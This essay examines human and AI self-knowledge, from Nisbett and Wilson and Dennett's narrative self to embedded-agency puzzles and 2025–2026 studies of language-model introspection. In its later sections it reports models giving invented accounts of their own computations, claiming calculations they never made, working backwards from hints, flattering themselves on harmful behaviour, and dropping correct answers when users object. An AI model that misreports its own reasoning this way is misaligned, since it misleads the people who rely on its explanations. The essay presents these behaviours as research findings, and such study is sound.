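The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it was worse. In that case the shoppers did not choose by position as such, and were right to deny that they had. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about what they feel, plan and are paying attention to. Their experiments are about the causes of choices, so they give no reason to doubt a woman who says she is planning to sell her house.

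### Is there a real narrator?

Velleman (2006), in *The Self as Narrator*, agrees with Dennett that people make up their own stories but denies that this makes the stories fiction. A man who tells himself he is going out to post a letter will turn back if he notices he has walked past the postbox, and so he makes his story true by acting on it. If Gilbert's robot also acted on its story, the story would help to steer it, and there would be a real narrator that told the story and carried it out.

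On Velleman's account, creating oneself requires only that one part of a system describe what the whole is doing, and that the description affect what happens next, though he acknowledges that the idea sounds paradoxical. Dennett could accept this mechanism and still say that the self is the character in the story. Velleman's reply also fits plans better than explanations after the fact. The split-brain patient had already pointed to the shovel when he told his story about the chicken shed, so he could not have pointed to it in order to fit the story.

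Galen Strawson objected in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that many people do not experience their lives as stories and live no worse for it. He counts himself among them. He knows he has a past, but has no sense that the self he is now was there in it. This is a serious objection to anyone who thinks a good life requires a life story. It is weaker against Dennett, because other people can still interpret what Strawson says and does as the behaviour of one consistent character, whether or not he thinks of himself that way.

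Dan Zahavi objects that every experience is present to a subject from the start, and that people need this first-person point of view before they can tell stories about themselves. A baby with earache can't tell stories, but its pain already seems to hurt someone. Dennett quotes David Hume, who looked inside himself and found only perceptions, never a self that had them. Zahavi can agree with Hume, because by "subject" he means the way the pain is present to the baby and to nobody else, not a further thing to find. A pattern in behaviour doesn't explain that, so Dennett's theory seems to be about a different sense of "self". Menary similarly contrasts the abstract self of Dennett and Velleman with an account that ties narratives to an embodied agent.

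### How much of itself can an agent represent?

Anything that plans ahead needs some idea of what it will do later. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this idea can't be complete by comparing two agents. Alexei plays a video game and could in principle hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. An exact model of her world would have to include an exact model of Emmy, which would be as big as Emmy.

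Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of memory, and their contents have no pattern that would allow a shorter description. A complete record of the agent's state takes 1,000 bits, which leaves no room for anything else. Even a record that leaves itself out takes up half the memory, because it needs 500 bits to copy the other 500. (A program can contain a full description of its own code, and Demski and Garrabrant use such programs in their examples. But the code stays the same while the program runs, whereas the contents of its memory keep changing.)

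Exact self-prediction also takes too long. If an agent needs ten seconds to make a decision, predicting it by going through the same steps at the same speed also takes ten seconds, so the prediction comes no sooner than the decision. Some decisions may have shortcuts, as the path of a lone glider does. But no shortcut can work for every decision of an agent that is free to use it, because the agent could run the shortcut first, learn that the predicted answer is yes, and then say no.

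A useful self-model therefore has to leave most things out, and beliefs and goals are good things to keep. A woman who wants to catch the 8.15 and believes that the station is ten minutes away can predict that she will leave home by about eight. She can promise to call someone from the train, and she will probably keep the promise even if she has to look for her keys. In effect she is taking the intentional stance towards herself, and it fails her in the same cases where it fails other people. Smith, for example, may sincerely predict that he will walk past the chocolate but be wrong.

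### Five dollars or ten

Knowing what one will do can make it harder to work out what one should do. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It predicts that it will take the $10. To compare the options, it must also consider what would happen if it took the $5. The usual formula for the probability that it would then have $5 is:

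P(has $5 | takes $5) = P(has $5 and takes $5) / P(takes $5)

If the agent is certain that it won't take the $5, both probabilities on the right are zero, and 0/0 has no value.

An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can do worse. Suppose it takes the $5 if it can prove that this leads to more money than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. It seems it should never find such a proof. But consider the statement S, "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

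1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. Logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, S is true.

The agent can prove step 5 itself. According to Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, an agent that can prove "if there is a proof of S, S is true" can also prove S. So it proves S and takes the $5.

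People have no trouble with this choice. A woman imagining taking the $5 may think that she would have to be blind to do it, but she still sees that she would end up with less money. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody yet understands how people do this.

One remedy is for the agent to occasionally act at random, so that it is never certain what it will do and can learn the effects of each action. But a rare random act may not have the same effects as a habit. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is a perfect judge of character. A random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but an applicant who regularly stole would not get the job.

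### Predictions that undo themselves

An agent may also react to a prediction about itself. Demski and Garrabrant imagine drawing a map of an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. For the same reason, nobody can correctly tell a child what he is about to do if he always does the opposite of what he hears.

Some people who react against predictions can still be told accurate ones. Suppose a woman dislikes being predictable. If she hears that she will go to a party with probability q, her real probability of going becomes 0.8 − 0.5q. Hearing 80% makes her real probability 40%, and hearing 40% makes it 60%. But hearing about 53% makes it about 53%, so that prediction is accurate. No probability would be accurate for a man who goes whenever he hears one below 50% and otherwise stays at home.

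Other predictions come true because someone makes them. If a person would fulfil any of several predictions, whoever chooses which one to tell him has some control over what he does. Velleman's narrator makes that choice himself. When he tells his friends that he is going to run a marathon, he is partly predicting it and partly making it happen.

### How a model says it adds

When a language model describes how it did something, researchers can compare the description with the model's internal calculations. Nisbett and Wilson could not make this comparison with their shoppers.

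In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

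This explanation is plausible, but it isn't self-knowledge. The researchers repeated their analysis on the conversation where they asked the question and found the same two kinds of path. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and that training separately shaped how it adds. The model's answer was worded as an account of what it had done, although one could defend it by saying that people sometimes ask "How did you get that?" when they want a justification, and carrying the 1 does justify 95.

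Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more worrying case. When researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding the two paths for addition, because the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

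Anthropic has since reported that Claude has a small internal workspace that plays no part in most of what it does. When the workspace was blocked, Claude could still talk normally but lost its higher-order abilities. If a model can report only what enters this workspace, this would help explain why its descriptions leave out how it adds numbers. It would also make Claude somewhat like the bundle of systems Gazzaniga described.

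### Habits from training

Models do better at describing some learned habits. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices that were never described as risky. When they then asked a model how it chose between two lotteries, it called itself risk-seeking. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says that this requires the model to use privileged access to its own internals, which outsiders lack.

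Dillon Plunkett and colleagues made it harder to succeed by guessing. They trained two OpenAI models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for each feature of the options. The models could then report how much weight they gave each feature, without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from a general theory of how people or AI systems choose. This seems to be real self-knowledge, though the models may have stored facts about themselves during training rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

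Such knowledge does not seem to extend far. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine sets of tasks. In one, they measured, for each of many school and university subjects, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked for predictions of these rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions followed the real differences perfectly, and 0 that they did not follow them at all.

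| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
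| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

These models were apparently using a theory of how AI systems behave, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants used a theory of why people buy stockings. Asking about the model itself did make the estimates more flattering. On harmful behaviours, the models' estimates for themselves were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general.

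The results are compatible with those of Betley and Plunkett, who had just trained a strong and specific habit into each model. Blandfort and Pawar asked about finer differences, such as whether a model gives in more often on questions about law than on those about physics. They also trained models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their old behaviour.

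Other training has helped more. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small addition to a model, trained on many copies of the model in which researchers had implanted known habits. When the researchers attached it to new copies, these reported their own habits accurately, including kinds that had not appeared in its training. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to answer questions such as whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. The models improved, but not consistently by using privileged access. This may not matter for predicting a model, but it matters a great deal for finding out whether the model has self-knowledge, since an outsider could have learned the same thing.

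### Noticing an inserted concept

Stored facts can't as easily explain a model's reports about a passing state. Lindsey recorded Claude's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a list of numbers representing bread. He then told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added these numbers to its activity partway through its processing, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

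To succeed, the model had to detect the injection, say so before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that mentioned the concept first might have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The ordinary Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions. In one odd failure, it denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm.

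Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the test with the shovel. He asked a model to name the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had also injected the concept "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word and to give a reason. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect. The model was therefore drawing on a record of its earlier state, as someone with self-knowledge would, but it made up the reason it gave.

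In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected up to 54% of injections and Llama up to 32%, depending on where the researchers injected the concept. Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%. 75% of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", whatever the injected concept was.

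Even correct names may not show that a model recognised the concept, because adding the numbers for bread makes the model more likely to say "bread" anyway. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people combine a real signal with an invented explanation.

Some of the detections are doubtful too. At one setting, injections made Qwen say yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as if it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about thoughts injected into itself, so the effect seems real at that setting. At many others, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had.

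*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the mechanism that lets Google's Gemma 3 27B detect injected thoughts. Some features in the network respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that normally make the model answer no. This mechanism appears only after post-training. Before post-training, the model reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The trained model's tendency to refuse requests also hides some of this ability. When the researchers removed that tendency, detections rose from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%.

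Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models are detecting. They added trials in which, instead of injecting a concept, they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injection in these trials. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. The models may therefore have been reacting to anything unusual.

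Singh and colleagues add that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers got too large. The rule would be accurate, but it would not be thinking about its own state, just as a smoke alarm does not think about smoke. This seems right, and it means the successful detections are self-knowledge only in the limited sense that the report depends on something inside the model that a reader of the prompt could not know. Nobody has shown that the model also represents this as a fact about itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing self-reports about decisions by checking whether the report and the decision share the same computation. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would presumably fail this test.

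A model can also fail to report a state that clearly affects it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected states that represent pain. The states changed the models' behaviour, and a probe could still detect them at the point where the answer formed. When asked, the models reported pain no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. Yet a model could learn to name the state without error. The information was already available to it, so its earlier failure to report the state was not evidence that the state was absent.
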